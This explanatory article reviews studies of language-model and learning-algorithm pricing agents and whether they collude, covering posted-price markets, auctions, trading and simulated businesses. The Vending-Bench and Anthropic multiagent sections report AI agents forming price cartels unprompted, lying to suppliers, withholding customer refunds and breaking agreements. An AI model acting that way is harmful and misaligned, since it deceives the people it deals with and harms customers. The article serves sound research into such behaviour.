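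The pairs with a Q-learner never met the 5 percent criterion, and for such runs the study reports only the lower of the two final prices, so the 2 and 8 percent are minimums. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to keep prices stable. The Q-learner may also have simply been a poor partner. At the reported exploration rate, it would make only about 250 random moves in all its training, while the table in the 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues had 3,375 cells to fill. The Q-learners in that study also coordinated badly with unfamiliar partners, even other Q-learners.

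### From two sellers to five

The same authors also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. Prices rose with the third seller and then fell: the published figures are 22 percent above the Nash price for two sellers, 36 for three, 11 for four and 3 for five. All four percentages use the Nash price for *two* sellers, 1.47, as the baseline. The true competitive price falls as sellers join, because each of them has more rivals to lose customers to, while the monopoly price rises. Solving the two pricing conditions from the first section for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

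| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Above Nash | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | at least 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | at least 15% | at least 0.26 |

Measured this way, four sellers charged about the same percentage above the competitive price as two did, and five still charged well above it. None of the five-seller runs met the 5 percent criterion, so the study again reports the lowest final price, which makes those figures minimums. The price index does fall with more than three sellers, so adding sellers helped, but "3 percent" greatly understates how far the five agents' prices were above the competitive level.

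Three agents did better than two, unlike people in most laboratory markets, and charged exactly the monopoly price. The exact match may be luck, because the monopoly price with three sellers in this market is 2.00, a round number that agents might settle on without working out anything about profit. Multiplying all money amounts by 3.2, as Fish and colleagues did in some of their runs, would help separate the two explanations.

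Prices also took longer to converge with more sellers. Two agents met the criterion after 195 periods on average, three after 208 and four after 542. Part of this delay is built into the criterion, which requires every seller's price to be close to every other's. The number of pairs of prices that must be close rises from one with two sellers to ten with five.

### Four companies' models in one market

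Lee's experiment uses the same logit market with four sellers. The models are the cheapest that four companies offered in September 2026: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee turned their reasoning off or down to the minimum and gave them all a shortened version of P1, the wording that had led to the higher prices in the GPT-4 experiment. In four of the 11 market compositions, all sellers ran the same model. In six, two sellers ran one model and two ran another, and in the last, each seller ran a different model. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 periods and measured the outcomes over the last 50. No run stopped early, because a pilot had shown that stopping once prices looked stable would miss some later changes.

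| Models in the market | Profit index | Average index of the same models on their own | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
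| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

The Nash price here is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. GPT's average price was far above the monopoly level, so its negative index is not a sign of fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, where most customers buy nothing. The agents' plans contained no calculation of profit, only a rule to stay near their rivals' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Prices were also too high in four of the Gemini runs, where all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. In their notes they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although they were earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition.

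Averaged over all runs, the profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Gemini raised the index in each of its two-model markets, and the two-model markets without Gemini had a lower index than their models had in single-model markets. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices and to when they stop changing them. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, and both models rarely changed them after that, so markets that opened at higher prices tended to settle at higher prices.

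Most of these comparisons are weak because each market had only 20 runs. None of the seven mixing effects stays significant in Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons. The effect for Gemini and GPT changed sign between the first ten runs and the second ten. The best-supported effect is the fall in the market with all four models, which was almost the same size in both halves of the data.

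Lee's main conclusion is about profit, and prices give a different impression. Averaging the prices in the table gives 2.08 for the four single-model markets, 1.77 for the six two-model markets and 1.41 for the market with all four. Each model has the same weight in all three averages, so customers paid less on average when the models were mixed. The profit index doesn't show this because GPT's sellers overcharged so much in their single-model market that their profits were already low. Without GPT, the gap between single-model and two-model markets is much smaller (1.90 against 1.82), so most of the saving came from GPT's sellers overcharging less when they competed with other models.

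This removes much of the disagreement with Keppo and colleagues. They measured prices, and Lee's average price also fell when models were mixed. Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the agents' goals and information, while Lee kept those the same and varied the model. When Keppo and colleagues changed only the model, by pairing a large version with a small one, the price hardly moved. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which two sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs running the same model. The evidence so far suggests that buying software from different companies gives little reliable protection, at least in markets with two sellers. An impatient or poorly informed competitor lowers prices more, though the GPT-5-mini runs show that prices can stay above the monopoly level even then.

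### The seller who raises the price and the seller who profits

In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that keeps the price up often gains less from it than its rivals do. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, its sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79. The six-cent difference drew enough customers to DeepSeek's sellers to give them a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's. DeepSeek earned more in 14 of the 20 runs and Gemini in one, with five ties. In markets with only DeepSeek sellers, their profit index was just 0.24.

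Demand in this market explains why a slightly lower price earns more, but not why Gemini rarely responded to being undercut. After period 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and a Claude seller only 18 percent. Because sellers so rarely responded with a price cut, the cheaper seller could keep its advantage for the remaining periods. Economists have described the same pattern among firms, where the price leader keeps its price high and loses sales to followers that charge just below it.

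Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with all four models, but Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek there (0.16 against 0.12). Lee expects the ranking to change as companies replace their models, but considers the split between leader and beneficiary more lasting.

Keppo and colleagues also describe a leader in their market with one large and one small model, but their leader earned more than its rival. In the run they describe, the large model changed its price less often, and the small one gradually learned to stay near that price. Once the small model had settled at about 1.80, the large one moved to 1.75. At those prices, the large model earns 34.3 per period and the small one 30.0. The leaders fared differently in the two studies because "leader" means the steadier seller here and the more expensive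 one in Lee's study. In both studies, the seller a few cents below its rival earned more.

### One model, connected to the market in two ways

Sellers can also differ in how they connect a model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Martin Bichler and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich compared two designs in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. In the first, taken from Fish and colleagues, the model sees rival prices and sets a new price every period. The second calls the model only once every 25 periods. The model sees a summary of its own results and returns a probability for each price on a fixed list, and a program then draws prices at random from those probabilities. The second design is much cheaper to run, which matters for a shop selling low-value goods.

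Two agents of the first kind kept prices high, while two of the second kind drove them down close to the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers went back to the logit market and changed one part of the first design at a time, with five runs for each change. Asking for probabilities instead of a price made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, although individual runs varied widely. Prices were hidden from both sellers, so that result provides roughly the comparison missing from the study by Keppo and colleagues. It suggests that missing information can lower prices even when both sellers lack it equally.

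When agents had the full record and could see rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of their notes discussed the competitor's behaviour. With summaries and hidden rival prices, only 3 to 6 percent did, and the notes mostly discussed which prices had earned money. Bichler and colleagues reproduced much of the behaviour of the agent with summaries and hidden prices using a simple rule, which keeps most of the previous probabilities, gives more weight to prices that recently earned money, and rarely tries anything higher. Such an agent is unlikely to discover that both sellers would earn more at a higher price.

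A seller still has a reason to adopt a language model that does not keep prices high, because the model can be profitable. Over 2,000 periods, the second agent earned 71 to 72 percent of the joint profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, with ten runs per opponent. It did so mostly by undercutting them while they were still learning. Pairs of such algorithms took 100,000 to 10 million periods to reach competitive prices.

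The first agent's success depended more on its opponent. One opponent followed a fixed rule, raising its price a step after every sale and lowering it a step after every period without one. From period 3 the language model matched its price exactly, so the two shared the customers. That counted as a sale under the rule, and both prices reached the maximum by period 21. Another opponent was a faster learner that used the language model's visible price to work out what every possible price would have earned. It stayed one or two steps below the language model and took 71 percent of the joint profit over 300 periods. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 periods, and both prices then fell to roughly a fifth of the way from cost to the maximum. A market with different kinds of pricing software can therefore end up at the maximum price or much closer to the competitive one.

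### Two sellers who ask the same model

A different concern is that competitors might all rely on one provider. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) developed a theory in which two sellers ask the same model whether to charge a high or a low price and then follow its advice. Each seller earns 2 if both charge the low price and $2r$ if both charge the high price, where $r$ is between 1 and 2. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns $2 + r$ and the other earns $r$. With $r = 1.5$, the high price earns each of them 3, but a seller who undercuts gets 3.5 and leaves its rival with 1.5. A seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

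Two numbers describe the model. Its propensity $\theta$ is the probability that it leans towards high prices in a given round. Its output fidelity $\rho$ is the probability that the advice a seller receives matches that leaning, and ranges from 0.5, where the advice is random, to 1, where it always matches. The leaning is the same for both sellers in a given round, but errors in the advice are independent between sellers.

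From time to time, the provider retrains the model on what the sellers charged and earned. If high-price advice was followed by higher profits on average than low-price advice, $\theta$ goes up, and otherwise it goes down:

$$\log\frac{\theta_{n+1}}{1-\theta_{n+1}} \;=\; \log\frac{\theta_n}{1-\theta_n} + \gamma_n D_n$$

Here $D_n$ is the estimated difference in profit at the $n$-th retraining, and $\gamma_n$ is the size of the adjustment.

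Suppose $r = 1.5$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.8$. When a seller receives high-price advice, its rival receives the same advice 68 percent of the time. The seller then earns 2.52 on average, compared with 2.48 when it receives low-price advice, so retraining makes the model more inclined to recommend high prices. But a seller who received high-price advice and charged the low price instead would have earned 3.02 on average. High-price advice is associated with higher profit only because the rival tends to receive it too, and retraining doesn't separate this correlation from the effect of the seller's own price.

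This can happen only if the two sellers receive the same advice often enough. The threshold is

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{2-r}{r}}\right)$$

which is about 0.79 for $r = 1.5$. Below it, the model ends up recommending low prices wherever it starts. Above it, both low and high prices can be stable, and the starting point decides between them. With $\rho = 0.8$, a model that starts with $\theta$ below one third drifts down to zero, and one that starts above one third settles at two thirds. With $\rho = 0.95$, starting at just over 3 percent is enough to end up near 97 percent. If the advice always matches the leaning, high prices take over from any starting point between 0 and 1. Companies often want consistent answers for important decisions and turn off the randomness in a model's output to get them. In this theory, that makes high prices more likely.

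Infrequent retraining has a similar effect. Each retraining then uses more data, so chance is less likely to move a model that started on the high-price side to the low-price side.

Cao and Hu's theory makes the strong assumptions that there are only two prices and that the provider trains on the sellers' actual prices and profits. They argue that the second is plausible because several AI companies collect users' conversations by default, but that does not show that anyone trains a model on pricing results. The theory also involves no punishment or reaction to a rival's past prices, so its high prices would count as algorithmic collusion in the broad sense but not as tacit collusion.

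The most important assumption is that both sellers get the *same* leaning in each round. If the model formed its leaning separately for each request, one seller's advice would carry no information about the other's. High-price advice would then earn $2 - r$ less on average at every value of $\theta$, and retraining would always push prices down. The two sellers must therefore get matching answers, not just use the same model. That is plausible if both send nearly identical requests about the same market, and less so if they use different instructions and data.

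In the June 2026 revision of their paper, retitled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu add that using different AI providers makes the market more competitive. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, also conclude from a theoretical model that customers do worse when firms' algorithms make more similar predictions. Lee's pairing of Gemini with Claude is a counterexample to the simple rule that mixing models increases competition, since the mixed market had a higher profit index than the market with only Gemini or the one with only Claude. It does not refute Cao and Hu's theory, because nobody retrained those models on the market's results.

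## Does it happen in auctions, trading and simulated businesses?

Nearly all the agents described so far posted prices for similar products and could not write to each other. Companies could also use language models to bid for an item, decide how much to produce, trade on an exchange or run a whole shop, and researchers have built small versions of each of these. In some of them the agents could send messages. The collusive outcome differs between settings, and so do the people who pay for it:

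| Setting | Collusive outcome | Who loses | Could the agents send messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Bidders keep their bids low | The party selling the item | No |
| Quantity competition | Each firm leaves one product to the other and limits its own output | Customers | No |
| Double auction | Sellers hold out for high prices | Buyers | In some markets |
| Share trading | Informed traders hold back their orders | Other investors | No |
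| Simulated shops | Sellers agree on minimum prices | Customers | Yes, with one exception |

When agents arrange prices in messages, they collude explicitly. Such runs test whether a model will propose or accept a price-fixing deal, but they are poor evidence on whether it could keep prices high without one.

### Low bids in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Suppose two agents compete for a series of items, each worth 1 to both of them. If one agent bids 0.60, the other can win with 0.61, so competition should push the bids up to almost 1 and leave the bidders with almost no profit. If both bid 0.10 and the winner is chosen at random, each earns 0.45 per auction on average, and the seller gets a tenth of what the item is worth to the bidders.

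Low bids in the auction are harder to sustain than high prices in the standard pricing market. A seller who undercuts the monopoly price in the pricing market raises its profit by 22 percent, while a bidder who raises its bid from 0.10 to 0.11 wins every item and almost doubles its profit, from 0.45 to 0.89. The grim trigger deters the higher bid only if the discount factor is at least about 0.49, compared with 0.39 for undercutting in the pricing market.

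Fish and colleagues tested this kind of auction because Banchio and Skrzypacz had shown in 2022 that Q-learning programs learn to bid low in it, given enough time. The language-model agents bid low under only one of the two instructions, so wording strongly affects auction bids as well as posted prices.

Seeing past bids may affect Q-learning programs and language models in opposite ways. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), Q-learning bidders colluded only under specific conditions, and did so less once they had access to the bid history. In the pricing experiment by Bichler and colleagues, language models competed harder when they could not see their rival's past prices. If the same holds for bids, an auction house that publishes past bids might discourage collusion between Q-learning programs but encourage it between language models.

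### Two firms and two products

Lin and colleagues, at the California Institute of Technology, studied market division, in which competitors split up products, customers or regions so that they don't have to compete. In their market, two firms can each make two products, A and B. The firms choose quantities, and the price of each product depends on the total that both firms make of it:

$$p = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

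Economists call this Cournot competition. In the main version, one firm can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. Each agent receives its own quantities, market shares, prices and profits from the last 15 rounds. It also keeps two files, one for plans and one for insights, as the agents did in Fish and colleagues' experiments. The agents cannot send messages. Each run lasts 50 rounds, but the agents aren't told this.

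Two measures describe the outcome. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in one product, so with two firms it runs from 0.5, when they share the market equally, to 1, when one firm has all of it. Consumer surplus is the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. Lin and colleagues divide it by its value in the one-period Nash outcome, so a ratio below 1 means that customers are worse off than under competition. The demand formula gives these benchmarks:

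| Outcome | Units of each product | Price | Profit per firm | HHI | Consumer surplus ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: both firms make both products | 73.3 | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Monopoly: each firm makes only its cheaper product | 60 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In a run with two GPT-4.1 agents that the paper presents as representative, the HHI reached 1 for both products, meaning that a single agent made all the sales of each, and the consumer surplus ratio was 0.726. If output was the same for both products, that ratio implies about 62 units at $69 each, which is close to the monopoly outcome. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when their costs were almost equal, at $49 and $50. The effect persisted at all three levels of the model's randomness setting, with five runs at each level.

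Lin and colleagues also tested pairs of five other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the six models divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm customers. Dividing the market does not always harm customers, because a firm that has a product to itself may still make a lot of it. In one Claude run, an agent noted that its rival had abandoned A and was making 85 units of B. The price of A had jumped to $72.50, above the monopoly price. But with at least 85 units of B on the market, the price of B was at most $57.50, well below the competitive price. Across both products, customers lost at most about 5 percent of the competitive consumer surplus in that round. The HHI therefore measures specialisation, and a high value is evidence of collusion only when customers also do worse.

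Specialisation can be explained here without collusion, since each firm concentrates on the product it makes more cheaply. The instructions also encourage it by telling the agent that making very little of a product, "or even none", may be justified if it yields more profit, especially when costs are high. The runs with nearly equal costs are better evidence of collusion because cost differences give the firms little reason to specialise, although their instructions included the same advice.

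It is harder to explain why a firm would stay out. If the other firm makes 60 units of A at $70, a firm with a unit cost of $50 could add 20 units, push the price down to $60 and earn an extra $200 on top of its $1,800. Its rival would lose $600. The agents' instructions also recommend testing changes of 15 to 20 units. Lin and colleagues report that agents never went back into a market they had left, and conclude that they appeared to understand that the rival would retaliate. The agents' notes offer some support. One GPT-4.1 agent reminded itself to watch for "sudden retaliation", but a Claude agent wrote that it now had an opportunity to re-enter the market for a product it had given up. Nobody sent a firm back into its old market to test whether the rival would retaliate, so retaliation remains a guess about these agents, as it was for the GPT-4 sellers of Fish and colleagues.

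### Sellers and buyers in a double auction

Stock exchanges use a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid is at least as high as an asking price. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulates one in which both sides can be language models, with five sellers and five buyers of an unnamed metal. A lot is worth $80 to every seller and $100 to every buyer, and each agent can trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. Each trade takes place at the price halfway between the bid and the asking price.

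In most sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions did not suggest using messages to collude, but the researchers expected capable models to take the channel as a hint to do so. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each seller's written reasoning and scored it from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). Sellers who could send messages scored higher, and their asking prices converged over the session and stayed above $90. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above $90 after the first ten rounds.

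The sellers who could talk did not get rich from it. The number of trades in the last column comes from dividing the sellers' total profit by their average profit per lot, so it is only approximate:

| Sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, out of 150 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| With messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Without messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| All GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
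| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |
| All Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |
| With messages and a warning about monitoring | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| With messages and pressure to keep margins high | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| With messages, warning and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With messages, the average trade price rose by less than $3, and sellers closed roughly half as many deals. They seem to have held out together for prices that buyers refused to pay. With ten sessions per condition, the confidence intervals for both price and profit overlap, so the rise in price and the loss in profit are both uncertain. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude sellers, which more readily lowered their asks to get a trade. The group that mixed the two models had the highest average profit of the three groups, but the confidence intervals again overlap widely.

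A message presented as coming from the chief executive changed the price most, raising the average to about $96. It said that management tracked the average price of sellers' closed trades and would decommission sellers that did not keep healthy margins. A seller acting alone would also raise its price if its survival depended on the price per trade and not the number of trades, so the increase is weak evidence of collusion. A warning that the exchange was monitoring messages and could revoke licences lowered the price to $86 when sellers had not received the message about margins, but made almost no difference when they had.

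Agrawal and colleagues' choice of $90 as the competitive price is also questionable. Every seller wants to sell and every buyer wants to buy at any price between $80 and $100, so supply equals demand throughout that range, and $90 is just the midpoint. Prices above $90 mean that sellers got the larger share of the gains from trade, which they could have done by bargaining hard, without coordinating.

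A better benchmark requires traders with different valuations. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a famous 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, who showed that people in a double auction find the competitive price even though none of them knows it. Eleven buyers have private valuations from $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers have costs in the same range. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades. The agents see bids, asks and past trades but have no channel for messages. In each round, the program repeatedly picks an agent at random and lets it make an offer, up to 300 times. Struski and colleagues ran this ten times for each of three models, with five rounds per run. These are the results for the last round:

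| Traders | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Trades | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | $0.56 | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | $0.31 | 3.5 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | $0.23 | 6.2 | 91% |
| People in Smith's experiment | $2.03 | $0.07 | 6 | not reported |

People's prices moved closer to $2.00 over the five rounds, and so did GPT-5.4 mini's, more slowly. The two larger models did not improve steadily. Their average prices were not far from $2.00, but individual trades were well above and below it, and many worthwhile trades never happened. Collusion among sellers would have consistently benefited them at the buyers' expense, but in the last round Gemini's price was too high and GPT-5.4's was too low.

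In discussing the earlier double auction, Agrawal and colleagues give one-cent price cuts, made while the market is stuck, as an example of how sellers could signal that they want to cooperate. The GPT-5.4 traders also spent whole rounds improving their offers one cent at a time without closing the gap between buyers and sellers. This cost both sides money, and a third of the possible gains went unrealised. Struski and colleagues argue that such signals are hard to attribute to collusion if language models don't reliably reach the competitive price. Their market has different valuations and newer models, so their results can't show what the GPT-4.1 sellers were doing, but they make stubborn or clumsy bargaining a serious alternative explanation.

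### Trading on private information

In financial markets, collusion can take the form of trading less. The standard model is the Kyle market, named after the economist Albert Kyle, who introduced it in 1985. A few informed traders know what a share is really worth. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, for example because they need cash. A market maker, who takes the other side of every trade, sees only the total of all orders. Since a large total suggests that informed traders are buying, the price rises with it. With two informed traders:

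$$p = p_0 + \lambda\,(x_1 + x_2 + u)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting price, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the informed traders' orders, $u$ is the total order of the noise traders, and $\lambda$ is the amount by which the price rises per share. Suppose the price starts at $100, the share is worth $112, and each share ordered adds one cent. If the noise orders average out to zero, the expected results are:

| Informed traders' orders | Price | Profits |
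|---|---|---|
| 400 and 400 (Nash) | $108.00 | $1,600 and $1,600 |
| 300 and 300 (highest joint profit) | $106.00 | $1,800 and $1,800 |
| 450 and 300 (one breaks ranks) | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

The two traders are in the same position as firms that choose how much to produce. Each would like the other to trade less, because every extra share either buys raises the price for both. When both trade less, investors without private information lose more to them on average. The price also stays further from the true value, so it is less useful to everyone who relies on it.

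Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Dou, Goldstein and Ji replaced informed traders with Q-learning programs. The programs could not communicate, but they earned more than they would have under competition, and they did so in two quite different ways.

Traders can sustain collusion in one way by punishing a rival that trades too aggressively. A trader cannot see its rival's order, but it can see the price. If the price moves much further than two modest orders would explain, the rival may have placed a large order, and the trader responds with large orders of its own for a while. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. It works only if noise traders have relatively little effect on the price, since otherwise their orders would constantly trigger punishment or hide the rival's large orders.

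The other is a bias in learning, which can raise profits without any punishment. Suppose a program tries a large order just when noise traders happen to be buying heavily. The price shoots up, the program makes a loss, and it stops trying orders of that size. If an order does well by luck, the program tries it again and soon corrects its overestimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, especially on large orders, because the effect of noise on profit grows in proportion to the size of the order. Both programs end up trading cautiously, which happens to benefit them both.

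Cautious trading sustained by the threat of punishment is tacit collusion. Cautious trading caused by a learning bias counts as algorithmic collusion only in the broad sense, and that bias has no obvious equivalent in a language model that stops learning before the market opens. When language models trade cautiously in a Kyle market, researchers therefore have to establish the cause separately.

According to Fish and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has warned that AI programs might cooperate on their own to benefit a few sophisticated speculators at the expense of other investors. Dou and Goldstein have since studied AI traders that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) summarises their new finding that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices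 have risen and sell when they have fallen. Speculators can profit by pushing a price up, waiting for these investors to buy, and then selling to them. This manipulation would do a different kind of harm from holding back orders, because it moves prices away from the true value instead of slowing their approach to it.

### Vending machines with email

The most publicised cases of language models fixing prices come from a simulated vending machine business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built Vending-Bench 2 to test whether a model can keep track of a business while running it for a long time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an agent that orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and pays daily fees for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.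 TechFeed reports that they can email, trade with and send money to one another. In a July 2026 round, the models knew that their competitors were AI systems but not which model ran which machine, because they used human pseudonyms.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, used the email to organise a cartel. This was explicit collusion, and the model had not been instructed to do it. According to Claude World, an unofficial summary of the results, it recruited all three of its competitors to a price agreement. Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3 and that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The model also lied to suppliers and withheld refunds from customers. A newsletter from the business magazine Inc. quotes Andon Labs' judgment that the model was "highly motivated to win" and "took concerning actions more often than prior models".

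Later models have not become steadily more or less collusive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, found that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels but less than its predecessors, and found no cases of the deception seen in those earlier models. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Colluding less cannot explain the whole drop, because the model also did worse in the version where it had no competitors to collude with. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally. In one case, it planned to turn a competitor into a customer who depended on it for supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

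The July round put Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of one agreement. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its 65-cent margin by 1 cent and made it the cheapest seller at the location. As long as the others kept to the deal, customers gained almost nothing, because the lowest price had fallen by only 1 cent. They would benefit more only if the cheating led to further cuts.

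TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model (Sol) and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later proposed similar arrangements, such as setting price floors or splitting up products. It finished with about $7,000, slightly behind Sol's $7,400 and well ahead of Kimi's $3,200.

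The vending machine runs are good evidence that several leading models will propose or join price-fixing deals when they have a profit target, competitors and an email account. They are less informative about harm, because Andon Labs' results cover agreements, broken promises and bank balances, none of which measures how far prices rose above the competitive level. Agents also broke many of the agreements, so counting cartels probably overstates how long high prices lasted.

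### The same game with and without a private channel

An Anthropic experiment, reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), comes closer to separating explicit from tacit collusion. Between three and eight agents set prices for goods with the same wholesale cost, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. In some versions the agents could message each other privately, and in others they had no direct way to communicate and could see each other's prices only on a public board.

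With the private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on price floors by round 3. In round 1, one agent wrote that the wholesale price was 10 for everyone, that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and that it would be happy to coordinate who covered which niches. It was offering both classic cartel arrangements, a common price and a division of the market. This collusion was explicit and involved up to eight sellers, whereas people rarely manage to collude tacitly in groups that large.

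Anthropic attributes the result partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in similar situations, so they tend to choose the same price. This resembles the concern behind Cao and Hu's theory, in which two sellers take advice from the same model. But similarity does not always help the agents. Anthropic also had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents could communicate in this game too, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

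Without the private channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny, and Anthropic says that they "still colluded". Matching prices alone don't show collusion. If the goods are identical, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition would also push all eight agents to the same price, near the wholesale cost of 10. The matched prices were collusive only if they were well above 10 and the agents kept them there by reacting to each other. Anthropic published neither the price level nor a test of what happened when one agent cut its price.

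## How can a test tell collusion from prices that are high for other reasons?

Most of the studies described so far, including Anthropic's, judge collusion by an outcome, whether a price, a profit or an index. These figures don't show how a seller would have reacted to a price cut, and a price can be high for reasons unrelated to such a reaction. Tran and Yu, of the University of Massachusetts, designed a set of tests to distinguish collusion from prices that are high for other reasons. They applied them to thirteen prompted language models, small models they trained themselves, and Q-learning programs.

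### High prices that nobody defends

An agent can reach a high price index by misunderstanding its market. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, had an index of 13.1 in the standard market, which means its price was about thirteen times as far above the Nash price as the monopoly price is. That would have left customers badly off, but there was no collusion. The model earned 13 percent of the Nash profit and did not react to a price cut by its rival.

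Other agents follow a rule that happens to give a high or low price. For example, a seller might always add 0.50 to its unit cost of 1. Its price of 1.50 is close to the Nash price of 1.47, so it looks competitive. Expressing all amounts in a currency worth a tenth as much raises the cost to 10, the Nash price to 14.73 and the monopoly price to 19.25. The market is unchanged, so a seller that understood it would multiply its price by ten and keep the same price index. The seller with the fixed markup instead charges 10.50, and its index drops from 0.06 to −0.94.

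In one of their tests, Tran and Yu made this change of currency in seven set-ups where they had prompted open models to set prices. The index moved in six of them. Mistral-7B's index, for example, fell from 0.75 to 0.09. A researcher who used only the original currency would have placed this model three quarters of the way to monopoly, even though its price depended largely on the numbers in its instructions.

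An index that changes with the currency shows that the seller is following a rule about the numbers themselves. A steady index does not prove that the seller has a strategy, because a fixed markup also produces one. For example, a seller that always charges twice its cost posts 2.00 in one currency and 20 in the other, and its index is 1.17 both times.

### Why competitors' prices move together anyway

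A seller that cares only about today's profit still follows its rival's price. When the rival cuts its price, some of the seller's customers leave, so its share $s$ falls, and its best markup, $\mu/(1-s)$, falls with it. A regression showing that sellers react to each other in the recorded prices, like the one Fish and colleagues ran, therefore doesn't by itself show collusion.

The effect is large. In the standard market, the best response to a rival at 1.81 is about 1.618, and the best response to a rival at 1.63 is about 1.541. A seller that only best-responds therefore lowers its price by 7.7 cents when its rival cuts by 18. Dividing one by the other gives the response per unit of the cut:

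$$\text{response} = \frac{\text{fall in the rival's price}}{\text{size of the cut}} = \frac{0.077}{0.18} \approx 0.43$$

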